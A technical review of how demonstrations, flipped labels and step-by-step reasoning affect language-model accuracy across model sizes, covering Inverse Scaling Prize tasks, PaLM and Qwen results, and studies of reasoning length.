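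| | The bet | Expected value | What happened | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
| Demonstration | 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| Test question | 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No |

In all ten demonstrations, the bettor won when the expected value was positive and lost when it was negative, so answering yes only when the bettor won is always correct. That rule fails on every test question, because there the bettor lost when the expected value was positive and won when it was negative.

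The entrant who submitted the task chose the examples to have this pattern, but it could easily arise by accident. Suppose each bet's more likely outcome has the same sign as its expected value and occurs 90% of the time. Ten randomly chosen bets would then all fit the wrong rule about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

From the smallest model to the largest, PaLM scored 46.7%, 20.0%, 44.8% and 88.3% on this task. The smallest model was close to guessing, while the 8-billion-parameter model gave the answer that matched the outcome four times out of five. The largest mostly gave the answer that fit the odds and stakes. McKenzie and colleagues found strong inverse scaling on Anthropic's and DeepMind's models, which were all smaller than the largest PaLM. They also cite OpenAI's results, in which accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and then rose to 100% with GPT-4.

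(In the second version of their paper, Wei and colleagues accidentally swapped the 62-billion model's scores on Hindsight Neglect and NeQA, which is why Hindsight Neglect once appeared with 29% at that size. With the scores in their proper places, the contest's prompt gives 43.7%, 46.3%, 29.0% and 40.0% on NeQA, a clear dip and partial recovery instead of a slight decline.)

Adding a complete solved prompt, which includes a bet whose outcome and expected value disagree, gives the model a counterexample to the wrong rule. With this addition, PaLM scored 53.0%, 21.3%, 62.5% and 84.1%. The counterexample raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score by 18 points but hardly affected the 8-billion-parameter model's.

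Repetitive Algebra uses a different kind of coincidence. The prompt has ten solved equations followed by an eleventh to solve. The first nine all have the same answer, say 39, and the tenth has a different one, say 35. The eleventh, such as −11 = c + (−50), has the answer 39 again, and the model must choose between 39 and 35.

A model can answer the test question correctly by solving the equation or by copying the most frequent answer, but copying the most recent answer gives the wrong result. If small models copy the most frequent answer and larger ones copy the most recent, the score falls with scale even if the larger models are no worse at algebra. In the published example, the tenth equation and the test question both use the letter c, while the first nine equations use a. This may make the most recent equation seem the most relevant.

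Trends varied more between model families on this task than on Hindsight Neglect. Scores fell with size for GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models, but PaLM's rose with size, from 22.0% to 39.9%, 44.6% and then 90.6%. The smallest PaLM was apparently already copying the recent answer, so larger models could not score much lower. The largest model's 90.6% is harder to interpret, because either solving the equation or copying the frequent answer would produce it.

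### What a demonstration conveys

A demonstration could give a model several kinds of information: what kind of text to expect, which answers are allowed, how to lay out a reply and how to get from a question to its answer. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried to separate these by corrupting one feature of the demonstrations at a time. They tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations.

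| What they changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Paired each question with a random label from the allowed set | 0 to 5 points lower for nearly all models |
| Replaced the questions with unrelated sentences | 3 to 16 points lower in most setups |
| Replaced the labels with random English words | 5 to 16 points lower with ordinary scoring |
| Removed the questions or the labels, leaving no pairs | Close to or below the score without demonstrations |

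(Ordinary scoring here means option-probability scoring. With the reverse method, which picks the label that makes the question likeliest, random words cost 0 to 2 points.)

The first row surprised many researchers. It suggests that the models could already classify reviews and did not learn how from the solved ones. The demonstrations mostly specified that the task was classification and that the allowed answers were, for example, "positive" and "negative".

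Some results differ from the averages. Random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. With every label wrong, its classification scores fell by almost 10 points. In a later version of the paper, Min and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which reversed labels substantially lowered classification scores. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels if they had done better than guessing with the normal labels.

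A model that learns only the format from demonstrations does well on ordinary datasets, because the familiar way of getting from question to answer is also the right way. On most Prize tasks the familiar way is wrong, so demonstrations that convey only the format could make a model answer the easier, unintended task more reliably. That would explain why Cohere's largest model scored 8% on NeQA with plain demonstrations.

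Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a mathematical account of how demonstrations might select a task. They assume that each training document has an underlying concept, such as "a short biography", and that a model learns to work out the concept in order to predict the next word. A prompt full of examples then acts as evidence about which concept applies. The model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

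$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a concept. Let $\theta^*$ be the one that the experimenter intends. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a rival concept after $n$ demonstrations are

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\theta^*\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}$$

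where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average logarithm, per demonstration, of how well the rival predicts the prompt compared with the intended concept. If the rival predicts it worse, $r_n$ is negative and the odds shrink exponentially as demonstrations accumulate.

This gives a simple explanation of Hindsight Neglect. "Judge by the odds" and "judge by the outcome" predict the same answers in all ten demonstrations, so $r_n$ is zero and the model's choice between the rules depends on its prior preference. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help. But if each rule gives its own answer with 90% probability, adding a single bet on which the rules disagree shifts the odds between them by a factor of nine.

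The theory does not explain why PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model benefited from the counterexample and the 8-billion-parameter model did not, because it assumes a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly. To study the effect of size, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text. In one setting, networks with 4, 12 and 16 layers reached accuracies of 60%, 81% and 85% with the same kind of prompt. The 12-layer and 16-layer networks had equal loss on held-out text, and the researchers suggested that size may help models learn from examples in ways that the loss does not capture. The 95% intervals for those two networks' accuracies overlap, so the evidence is weak.

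Their artificial models reproduced other effects seen in large ones. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, but it recovered as more were added. They suggest that a prompt made of unrelated examples looks unlike ordinary text, which can make a model's predictions less accurate until the examples provide enough evidence of the task. The models also failed when the examples came from a concept absent from their training, as we would expect if examples select a known task rather than teach a new one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to practical, large-scale settings.

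### Flipped labels

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn from the pairing of questions and answers, because about half of them are still right on a two-label task. Reversing all the labels is a stronger test, because every label in the demonstrations then contradicts what the words mean. For example, every favourable film review is labelled "negative".

Jerry Wei and colleagues (not the Wei who led the PaLM tests on the Prize tasks) flipped the labels in the demonstrations in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They used 16 demonstrations per label and tested models from five families, including PaLM and GPT-3. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its usual score, and one that follows them scores far below 50%.

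With correct demonstrations, larger models scored higher. When all the labels in the demonstrations were flipped, small models stayed near or slightly above chance, while text-davinci-002, a tuned OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The largest models scored lowest because they learned most from the demonstrations. If the flipped labels had counted as correct, text-davinci-002 would have scored 77.5%, and scores would have risen with model size. So the same answers can show an inverse or a positive trend, depending on whether the experimenter wants the model to follow the words or the examples.

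Size does not fully explain this ability, which Jerry Wei and colleagues describe as emerging with scale. The accuracy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters fell only to about the level of guessing, and they grouped it with the small models because it behaved like them. OpenAI did not publish the size of text-davinci-002. The comparison within PaLM is cleaner because its models differ mainly in size. Their lowest accuracy with flipped labels was 31%. The Flan-PaLM models, which are PaLM models with further training on instructions, never fell clearly below 50%. The extra training apparently made them rely more on what the label words mean.

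A second experiment replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no hint of the right answer. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters scored about as well as guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter model did much better. Adding demonstrations also helped large models more than small ones. Instruction training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 9.6 points, so it helped models learn new labels even though it made familiar ones harder to override.

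These results are compatible with those of Min and colleagues, whose largest model was GPT-3. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3 could not reverse its answers. Both sets of results suggest that mid-sized models mostly recognise a task they already know, and that only some larger models reliably learn an unfamiliar mapping from the prompt.

### Tests on newer models

Small open models still have trouble following flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight demonstrations. On film reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones. Like GPT-3, it stopped following the meaning of the words but did not consistently follow the demonstrations. The paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate would be zero for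 any model because it is defined as the share of answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

Small models can sometimes learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including some with just over 1 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. The ability therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

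*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats the test on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It splits a model's preference between two labels into a part $R$ that follows the demonstrations and a part $P$ that follows the meaning of the words. Both parts grow with model size, but $R$ grows faster.

If the two parts add, the preference for the demonstrated label is $R+P$ when the labels are correct and $R-P$ when they are flipped. To use invented numbers, a small model with $R=1$ and $P=2$ would answer flipped examples by the label words' usual meanings, and a larger one with $R=5$ and $P=3$ would follow the demonstrations. The answers reverse at some size even though both parts grow smoothly, so an abrupt change in behaviour doesn't require a new ability to appear suddenly.

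Larger models also gained more from demonstrations on tasks with images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion parameters up to 32 demonstrations, on tasks that include images contradicting what the models had learned to expect. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations. In the hardest setting, 16 demonstrations raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 69.9% to 79.6%. The 27-billion-parameter model of the newer Qwen3.5 series went from 44.1% to 74.5%, which narrowed the gap between the two models from about 26 points to 5.

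The larger models also gained more in the hardest setting than in an easier one with the same answer format. This suggests that they learned something about the task from the demonstrations, as well as how to reply.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, examined how demonstrations change what happens inside models. In their task, the model receives a list of fruit names produced by a random walk on a hidden grid. It must infer the layout and name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The demonstrations used the same grid shape but put the fruits in different places, so the model could not copy an answer. The demonstrations raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on all five grid shapes.

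The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recover the grid from the model's internal activity. It worked about equally well with or without demonstrations, so the model had built a map of the grid in both cases. But erasing the map hurt predictions more when the prompt contained demonstrations. The demonstrations had made the model use information it already had but was not using to answer. This is good evidence that a model can have an ability despite a low zero-shot score, at least on this artificial task.

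On more familiar tasks, strong models often gain less from solved examples. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that proprietary models benefited less from them than weaker open models did. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) finds that solved examples rarely helped strong models beyond showing them the expected answer format. These results differ from those on flipped labels and misleading images, perhaps because a model that already understands a question can learn little from an example of it.

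Examples can also lower accuracy. They did so for nearly all the models in *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning under altered versions of real-world rules. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model trained to reason before answering, fell from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, while Qwen-2.5-72B stayed almost perfect. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports similar losses when reasoning models receive worked solutions to hard mathematics and science problems. For models like these, a comparison that gives every generation the same examples could understate how much the newer ones have improved.

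## Step-by-step reasoning before the answer

The solved examples in the last section mostly gave answers without reasoning. Wei and colleagues also tried adding reasoning to the fixed example they placed before every question. With the reasoning added, PaLM's scores rose with model size on several tasks where they had been U-shaped or flat with the plain example. The reasoning also lowered some scores, including the largest model's score on a task about rounding numbers.

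### One worked demonstration

This is the demonstration for Into the Unknown, slightly shortened:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Story | Aaron likes travelling and breakfast foods such as croissants. He planned a trip to Paris this summer but cancelled it at the last minute. |
| Question | Which new fact would best help explain why he cancelled? |
| Options | A. Aaron likes croissants. B. Aaron got an internship offer. |
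| Reasoning | Let's think step by step. We already know about the croissants, and they don't explain the cancelled trip. The internship gives him another plan for the summer, which can explain it. |
| Answer | So the answer is B. |

The plain fixed demonstration has the same story, question, options and answer but omits the reasoning, so the choice of example cannot explain a difference between the two.

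The scoring rule also changes from option probability to exact match, and Wei and colleagues added the phrase "So the answer is" to the worked version, which lets a program find the answer in the model's text.

The reasoning shows the model a method and also lets it work through steps before answering. In the example above, the method is to check each option against the story, which also solves the test questions. In the demonstration for Pattern Match Suppression, the reasoning is that a sixth at-sign would be predictable, so the ending must be an asterisk. Without this reasoning, the demonstration is ambiguous, because a model could just as well learn from it to switch symbols.

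### Results on ten tasks

The table gives scores in percent for PaLM at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, from the version of the paper published at the EMNLP conference in 2023. It omits Prompt Injection, which is scored by loss instead of a percentage.

| Task | Plain fixed demonstration | Worked demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 53.7, 54.7, 32.7, 61.7 (U-shaped) | 53.7, 52.7, 69.3, 89.0 (positive) |
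| Into the Unknown | 52.2, 50.8, 28.4, 47.5 (U-shaped) | 47.4, 54.6, 60.4, 83.4 (positive) |
| Hindsight Neglect | 54.0, 14.0, 61.3, 86.7 (U-shaped) | 54.9, 56.5, 90.8, 97.1 (positive) |
| Redefine | 69.3, 65.2, 64.6, 65.3 (flat) | 47.8, 62.5, 64.8, 71.4 (positive) |
| Repetitive Algebra | 7.4, 16.9, 36.8, 79.3 (positive) | 1.8, 46.0, 51.2, 64.5 (positive) |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0, 0.0, 12.5, 78.4 (U-shaped) | 99.6, 99.4, 99.8, 99.9 (flat) |
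| Sig Figs | 40.2, 34.3, 31.1, 72.8 (U-shaped) | 31.6, 37.2, 14.2, 43.1 (U-shaped) |
| Memo Trap | 55.1, 53.1, 69.7, 65.9 (other) | 4.5, 77.1, 90.4, 82.5 (other) |
| Resisting Correction | 96.1, 88.8, 96.7, 98.3 (U-shaped) | 0.8, 87.4, 99.3, 98.4 (other) |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 2.8, 0.0, 0.2, 0.2 (inverse) | 1.8, 87.1, 42.0, 52.2 (other) |

The clearest reversals are on NeQA and Into the Unknown. Between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models, scores on both tasks drop by more than 20 points with the plain example but rise with reasoning. On NeQA, reasoning improves only the two largest models, adding 37 points for the 62-billion model and 27 for the 540-billion model. The 540-billion model gained less because it made fewer errors without reasoning. Reasoning removed 71% of its errors, compared with 54% of the 62-billion model's.

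Averaged over the ten tasks, reasoning changed PaLM's scores by −18.7, +28.3, +24.8 and +12.5 points, from the smallest model to the largest. It hurt the smallest model and helped the other three, but the gain shrank with size among those three, so the common summary that reasoning helps larger models more is only partly right here. The 8-billion-parameter model gained most because, without reasoning, it was at the bottom of several U-shaped scaling curves. Two tasks, Pattern Match Suppression and Modus Tollens, account for two-thirds of its gain.

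The Modus Tollens result is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model could get a perfect score by copying the "Yes" from the demonstration. Even the 1-billion-parameter model scored 99.6%, although it did badly with worked demonstrations on other tasks.

Redefine's positive trend is also less impressive than it sounds. The largest model gained 6 points while the smallest lost 21, and Wei and colleagues call the rise a by-product of the smaller models' losses. The 1-billion-parameter model scored close to zero on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, probably because it failed to produce an answer in the required form.

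### Where reasoning lowered the score

On Sig Figs, the largest model fell from 72.8% to 43.1%. The preprint gives 32.5% instead of 43.1%, but the same figures for the three smaller models, and neither version explains the discrepancy. In both versions, the largest model lost about 30 points or more on a task that has a simple step-by-step method.

The largest model also lost 15 points on Repetitive Algebra, where working through an equation should help. With the plain example, it may have earned part of its score by copying the most frequent answer, whereas a model that writes out a solution has to do the algebra.

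With step-by-step reasoning, performance on Memo Trap falls from 90.4% to 82.5% between the second-largest model and the largest. With the plain example, it falls less between the same two models. Every model with at least 8 billion parameters still does better with reasoning than without it.

The paper's description of Pattern Match Suppression doesn't match its results. The preprint's text lists it among the tasks whose trend became "positive (monotonically increasing)", but the table labels the trend "Other" and gives scores of 1.8%, 87.1%, 42.0% and 52.2%. The EMNLP version omits "monotonically increasing" but still calls the trend positive. The table's label is correct, since the score falls by 45 points between the 8-billion and 62-billion models.

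This correction doesn't change the paper's headline count. Wei and colleagues write that four of the nine tasks that were U-shaped with one random example became positive. According to the table's labels, the four are NeQA, Into the Unknown, Redefine and Hindsight Neglect. Redefine was actually flat with one random example, not U-shaped.

### Asking for reasoning without showing it

An experiment in the EMNLP version asks models to reason without giving them a method for the task. Wei and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the default prompt, let the model continue, then added "So the answer is" and took the next words as the answer. They left out the 1-billion-parameter model because it had shown little ability to reason in writing.

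These are the scores at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on five of the tasks:

| Task | Default prompt | With "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 46.3, 29.0, 40.0 | 50.0, 33.7, 35.3 |
| Into the Unknown | 49.6, 36.0, 36.7 | 45.0, 38.4, 39.0 |
| Redefine | 64.7, 56.7, 44.1 | 25.6, 28.9, 17.0 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 | 20.7, 20.9, 13.2 |
| Modus Tollens | 0.0, 57.7, 76.0 | 46.3, 67.6, 95.4 |

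With the instruction, scores on NeQA and Into the Unknown were lower at 540 billion parameters than at 8 billion, whereas with the worked demonstration they rose. Of the ten tasks, only Pattern Match Suppression and Modus Tollens clearly benefited at all three sizes. On Memo Trap, no model scored above 1.1%.

PaLM was a base model with no training in following instructions, and on the tasks where its scores fell, it often wrote only blank lines after the instruction. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a model would perform if it reasoned but had to find the method itself, so the method in the demonstration may not explain the whole effect.

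### Why the benefit depends on size

To gain from written reasoning, a model has to keep to the form of the demonstration, write intermediate statements that are true and relevant, and draw the right conclusion from them. Wei and colleagues suggest that the smallest PaLM lacked the capacity for this. A simple calculation illustrates how such a lack could change the direction of a trend. Suppose that a solution takes three steps, that a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and that any wrong step spoils the answer. Its score with reasoning is then

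$$p^3$$

which is 22% when $p=0.6$, 51% when $p=0.8$ and 86% when $p=0.95$. If these were three sizes of model that all scored 50% when answering directly, reasoning would turn a flat trend into a steep positive one. It would do so by lowering the smallest model's score as well as by raising the largest's. (Real models sometimes reach the right answer despite a wrong step, so the formula is too harsh on small ones.)

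PaLM's results loosely fit this pattern. On NeQA, reasoning made no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped the 62-billion-parameter model a great deal. On Hindsight Neglect, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 42 points, but only to 56.5%, a little better than guessing. The size at which reasoning starts to help therefore depends on the task.

The benefit of CoT also depends on what makes the task difficult. Early evidence for CoT came largely from problems with several steps. Wei and colleagues adopted the method partly because of such results, including those of a 2022 study in which Suzgun and colleagues tested hard tasks from the BIG-Bench collection. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) later analysed more than 100 papers and ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. They found strong benefits mainly on mathematics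 and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere.

Into the Unknown and Memo Trap require little mathematics or formal logic, yet step-by-step reasoning raised the largest PaLM's scores by 36 and 17 points, respectively. This is probably because these tasks have a tempting wrong answer and the demonstrations show how to avoid it. Ordinary benchmarks have less of this difficulty for demonstrations to remove.

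More recent evidence complicates the idea that errors pile up step by step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracks a response's "value", roughly the chance that it will end in the right answer, after each step. With thinking turned on, the share of responses with a high value from start to finish rose from 24% to 61%. The share was also higher for larger models than for smaller ones, at 39% compared with 25%. Almost all of the increase came from responses that would otherwise never have had a high value. So thinking and size both seem to help mostly by starting the model on the right track, which the multiplication above leaves out.

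### Vision-language models with and without CoT

The PaLM experiments used tasks that contestants had designed or chosen because larger models failed them. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for the same failures in ordinary benchmarks. They tested 19 open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models come from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 families and have about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Each answered 29,386 questions under direct prompting, with its thinking mode off and an instruction to give only the answer.

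The researchers compared every pair of models within a family on each subtask, such as "Jigsaw" or "Organic Chemistry". For each pair they counted the questions on which the two models differed:

$$\text{Net} = F_{\text{small}} - F_{\text{large}}$$

Here $F_{\text{small}}$ is the number of questions that only the smaller model got right, and $F_{\text{large}}$ is the number that only the larger one got right. In Jigsaw, for example, the model has to pick the image that is the missing piece of another. Of its 150 questions, 45 were answered correctly only by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 9 only by the 30-billion-parameter one. The net count is 36, or 24% of the questions, which is the gap between the smaller model's accuracy (84%) and the larger model's (60%).

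A comparison counted as inverse scaling if the subtask had at least 20 questions and the smaller model's net advantage was at least 5. Of the 10,434 comparisons, 375 (3.6%) met both conditions. The larger model was ahead by at least 5 in 48% of comparisons, so the cases of inverse scaling are exceptions to the usual trend.

Many of these cases are also local dips in a curve rather than long declines. When the researchers compared only the smallest and largest models of each family, they found 9 cases in 666 comparisons. In some pairs, it is debatable which model is larger. For example, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. When the researchers excluded all mixture-of-experts models, 193 cases remained.

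Saxena and colleagues then reran both models in every case with an instruction to think step by step before answering. Rerunning both was important because some models had written out reasoning even under the direct prompt. If only the smaller model of a pair had done so, the case would have reflected a difference in how the models responded to the prompt more than a difference in ability.

With CoT, the smaller model's median net advantage fell from 8 questions to 0. Of the 375 cases, 96 still met the threshold, 178 fell between the two thresholds, and 101 reversed, with the larger model ahead by at least 5 questions. The larger models correctly answered 43.5% of the questions they had lost under direct prompting.

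About 43% of this shift in the gap came from the smaller models getting worse. They lost 3.9 points on average, while the larger models gained 5.2, and they became less accurate in 251 of the 375 cases. PaLM showed the same pattern on Redefine. Some of the shift would probably have happened without CoT, because the researchers had picked these cases for the smaller model's good results in the first run.

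The results differed widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Cases | Median net, direct to CoT | Persisted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME (yes-or-no questions about images) | 35 | +7 to +4 | 17 | 7 |
| BLINK (visual perception, often across several images) | 95 | +10 to +3 | 40 | 17 |
| MMT-Bench (general visual tasks) | 87 | +7 to 0 | 22 | 16 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 17 | +8 to −2 | 2 | 6 |
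| MMMU test set (university subjects) | 105 | +7 to −3 | 8 | 41 |
| MMBench (general visual tasks) | 14 | +12 to −14 | 1 | 10 |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that CoT helps when a model has recognised what is in the image and must reason about it, but not when it has misread the image. They didn't test this explanation, but the contrast between MMMU and BLINK supports it, as does one of their examples. When asked which of four pictures was a real photograph, the largest Qwen model went through them one by one and rejected the real one because the texture of some pillars looked too uniform. The 4-billion and 8-billion models chose correctly with and without CoT.

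MMBench fits less well. Coarse perception, one of its categories, showed inverse scaling in three of the four model families, yet 10 of the benchmark's 14 cases of inverse scaling reversed.

### Models that reason by default

Experimenters had to add something to the prompt to make PaLM reason step by step, but many current models do so by default. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that Qwen3.5-4B and LFM3-1.7B reason unless told not to, and that Gemma 4 has a thinking mode from 2.3 billion parameters up. It also reports that two large open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, have low, high and maximum reasoning settings and default to the maximum. When a model reasons by default, a question with no added instructions produces a CoT score, and experimenters have to turn reasoning off to get a direct-answer score.

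The small sizes in that list suggest that the 1-billion-parameter PaLM failed as much because of its training as because of its size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that CoT still needs a sufficiently large model, but that the required size is shrinking, partly because developers now fine-tune models for CoT.

#### What an instruction to reason still adds

The instruction to reason step by step adds little when a model already writes out its steps. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three 2024 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Mathstral is trained for mathematics, and Qwen2.5 is a general model with good reasoning scores. Llama-3.1 has no special training in reasoning and sometimes states an answer before trying to justify it.

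| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best score with worked examples from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |

The instruction raised Llama's score by 14 points and the others' by about 2. Worked examples helped Llama and hurt the other two. Mathstral scored 16 points higher than Llama when given the problem alone, but 6 points lower with worked examples. These models are about the same size, so this isn't a scaling trend. But it shows that a prompt that once brought out the abilities of the strongest models can now make a model score below its ability.

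The style of the examples seems to be part of the problem. When Pushkin and colleagues used Mathstral's own solutions as examples, its score recovered to 83.6%. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* also reports that examples written by strong models generally worked better than the traditional ones, and in one setting Qwen2.5-72B did better with them than with no examples.

Telling a model to reason step by step may add nothing if the model has a built-in reasoning mode. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems with reasoning on or off, with or without the instruction "Solve this step by step", and at four levels of output randomness. Turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy from 7% to 55%. With reasoning on, the model solved 87 of 156 problems without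 the instruction and 85 with it. The instruction made no difference at one level of randomness, hurt at two and helped at the fourth, by at most three problems. Each setting was run only once, so differences this small could easily be chance.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested models trained to reason, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on six mathematics benchmarks. They report that instructions or worked examples raised accuracy in 72% of cases. On GSM8K, "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 5.7% to 32.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 82.7% to 92.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

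However, their scores without a CoT prompt look too low for models of this kind. The 32-billion-parameter model solved only 10% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% when the prompt included worked examples. Without a CoT prompt, many responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking. The CoT prompts may therefore have helped mostly by getting the models to reason at all, rather than by improving their reasoning.

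Outside mathematics, the effect is less predictable. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that asking Llama 3.1 to reason lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. On the paper's second, independently built test set, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 12.8% to 36.3%.

#### Thinking on and off at different sizes

Models whose thinking can be turned off allow a cleaner comparison, since the same model can answer with or without it. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that in Qwen3, the software turns thinking off by inserting an empty thinking section at the start of the reply, and the model has been trained to answer directly after it.

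*IndicIFEval* (2026) used this switch on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to test how well they follow instructions in 14 Indian languages. Thinking did almost nothing for the smallest model and added about 5 to 8 points for the others, and this gain did not clearly increase with model size. Thinking therefore raised scores above the smallest size without changing the direction of the trend, perhaps because this task has no distractor to overcome.

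Such comparisons call for caution for two reasons. The smaller Qwen3 models were trained to imitate the largest ones in both modes, so their thinking performance partly reflects those larger models rather than their own size alone. The switch also doesn't fully turn reasoning off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter model solved 63% of the problems from that 2024 mathematics competition with thinking on and 24% with it off, but its replies with thinking off still averaged about 4,000 tokens. Across three benchmarks and three model sizes, a judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies that were supposed to have none. The measured gap is therefore probably smaller than the gap between reasoning and answering directly.

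Thinking can also lower scores on easy tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on single characters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off than on. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same in both modes on the four tasks where its scores were nearly perfect.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that accuracy on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks mostly stayed flat or rose as Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini reasoned for longer. However, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it.

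## How the length of reasoning matters

Comparing a model with reasoning on and off is crude, because the model can write anywhere from a few words to many pages of reasoning before it answers. On some tasks, a model does worse the more it reasons. This is a second kind of inverse scaling, in which the amount of reasoning grows while the model stays the same.

### Two axes

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a question. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a scaling axis alongside model scale. The experimenter keeps the model's parameters fixed and varies a budget, such as the number of reasoning steps or separate attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes parallel scaling, in which a model makes several independent attempts, from sequential scaling, in which it extends or refines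 one line of reasoning. The experiments below concern sequential scaling.

A score can fall along either axis. These invented scores, in percent, are for two models of the same family on one task:

| Reasoning tokens | 10B model | 100B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 94 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 85 |

Both models get worse as they reason for longer (down each column). The larger model does better than the smaller one without reasoning but worse with 10,000 tokens of it (across each row). Whether performance improves or declines with model size therefore depends on how much each model reasons. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't ensure that they reason for the same length, because models write different amounts in response.

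More reasoning usually helps or makes no difference. *s1* (2025) plots accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition against the number of thinking tokens and uses the average slope to compare methods of lengthening the reasoning. The highest accuracy is 57%, at an average of 7,320 tokens. Every method in the paper levelled off or ran into a limit, such as the amount of text the model can handle, before reaching 100%.

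### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. They found no such decline on school arithmetic or on most of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, so they built their own set.

| Task | What the model has to do | What may mislead it |
|---|---|---|
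| Misleading Math | Count two things, such as an apple and an orange (the answer is always 2) | One to five sentences with irrelevant probabilities and other numbers |
| Misleading Python | The same | One to five pieces of code that suggest other ways to count |
| Grades Regression | Predict a student's grade from 0 to 10 from daily habits | Habits that have little to do with grades |
| Zebra Puzzles | Work out from clues who has which hobby, sport and so on | Irrelevant clues, except in the largest puzzles |

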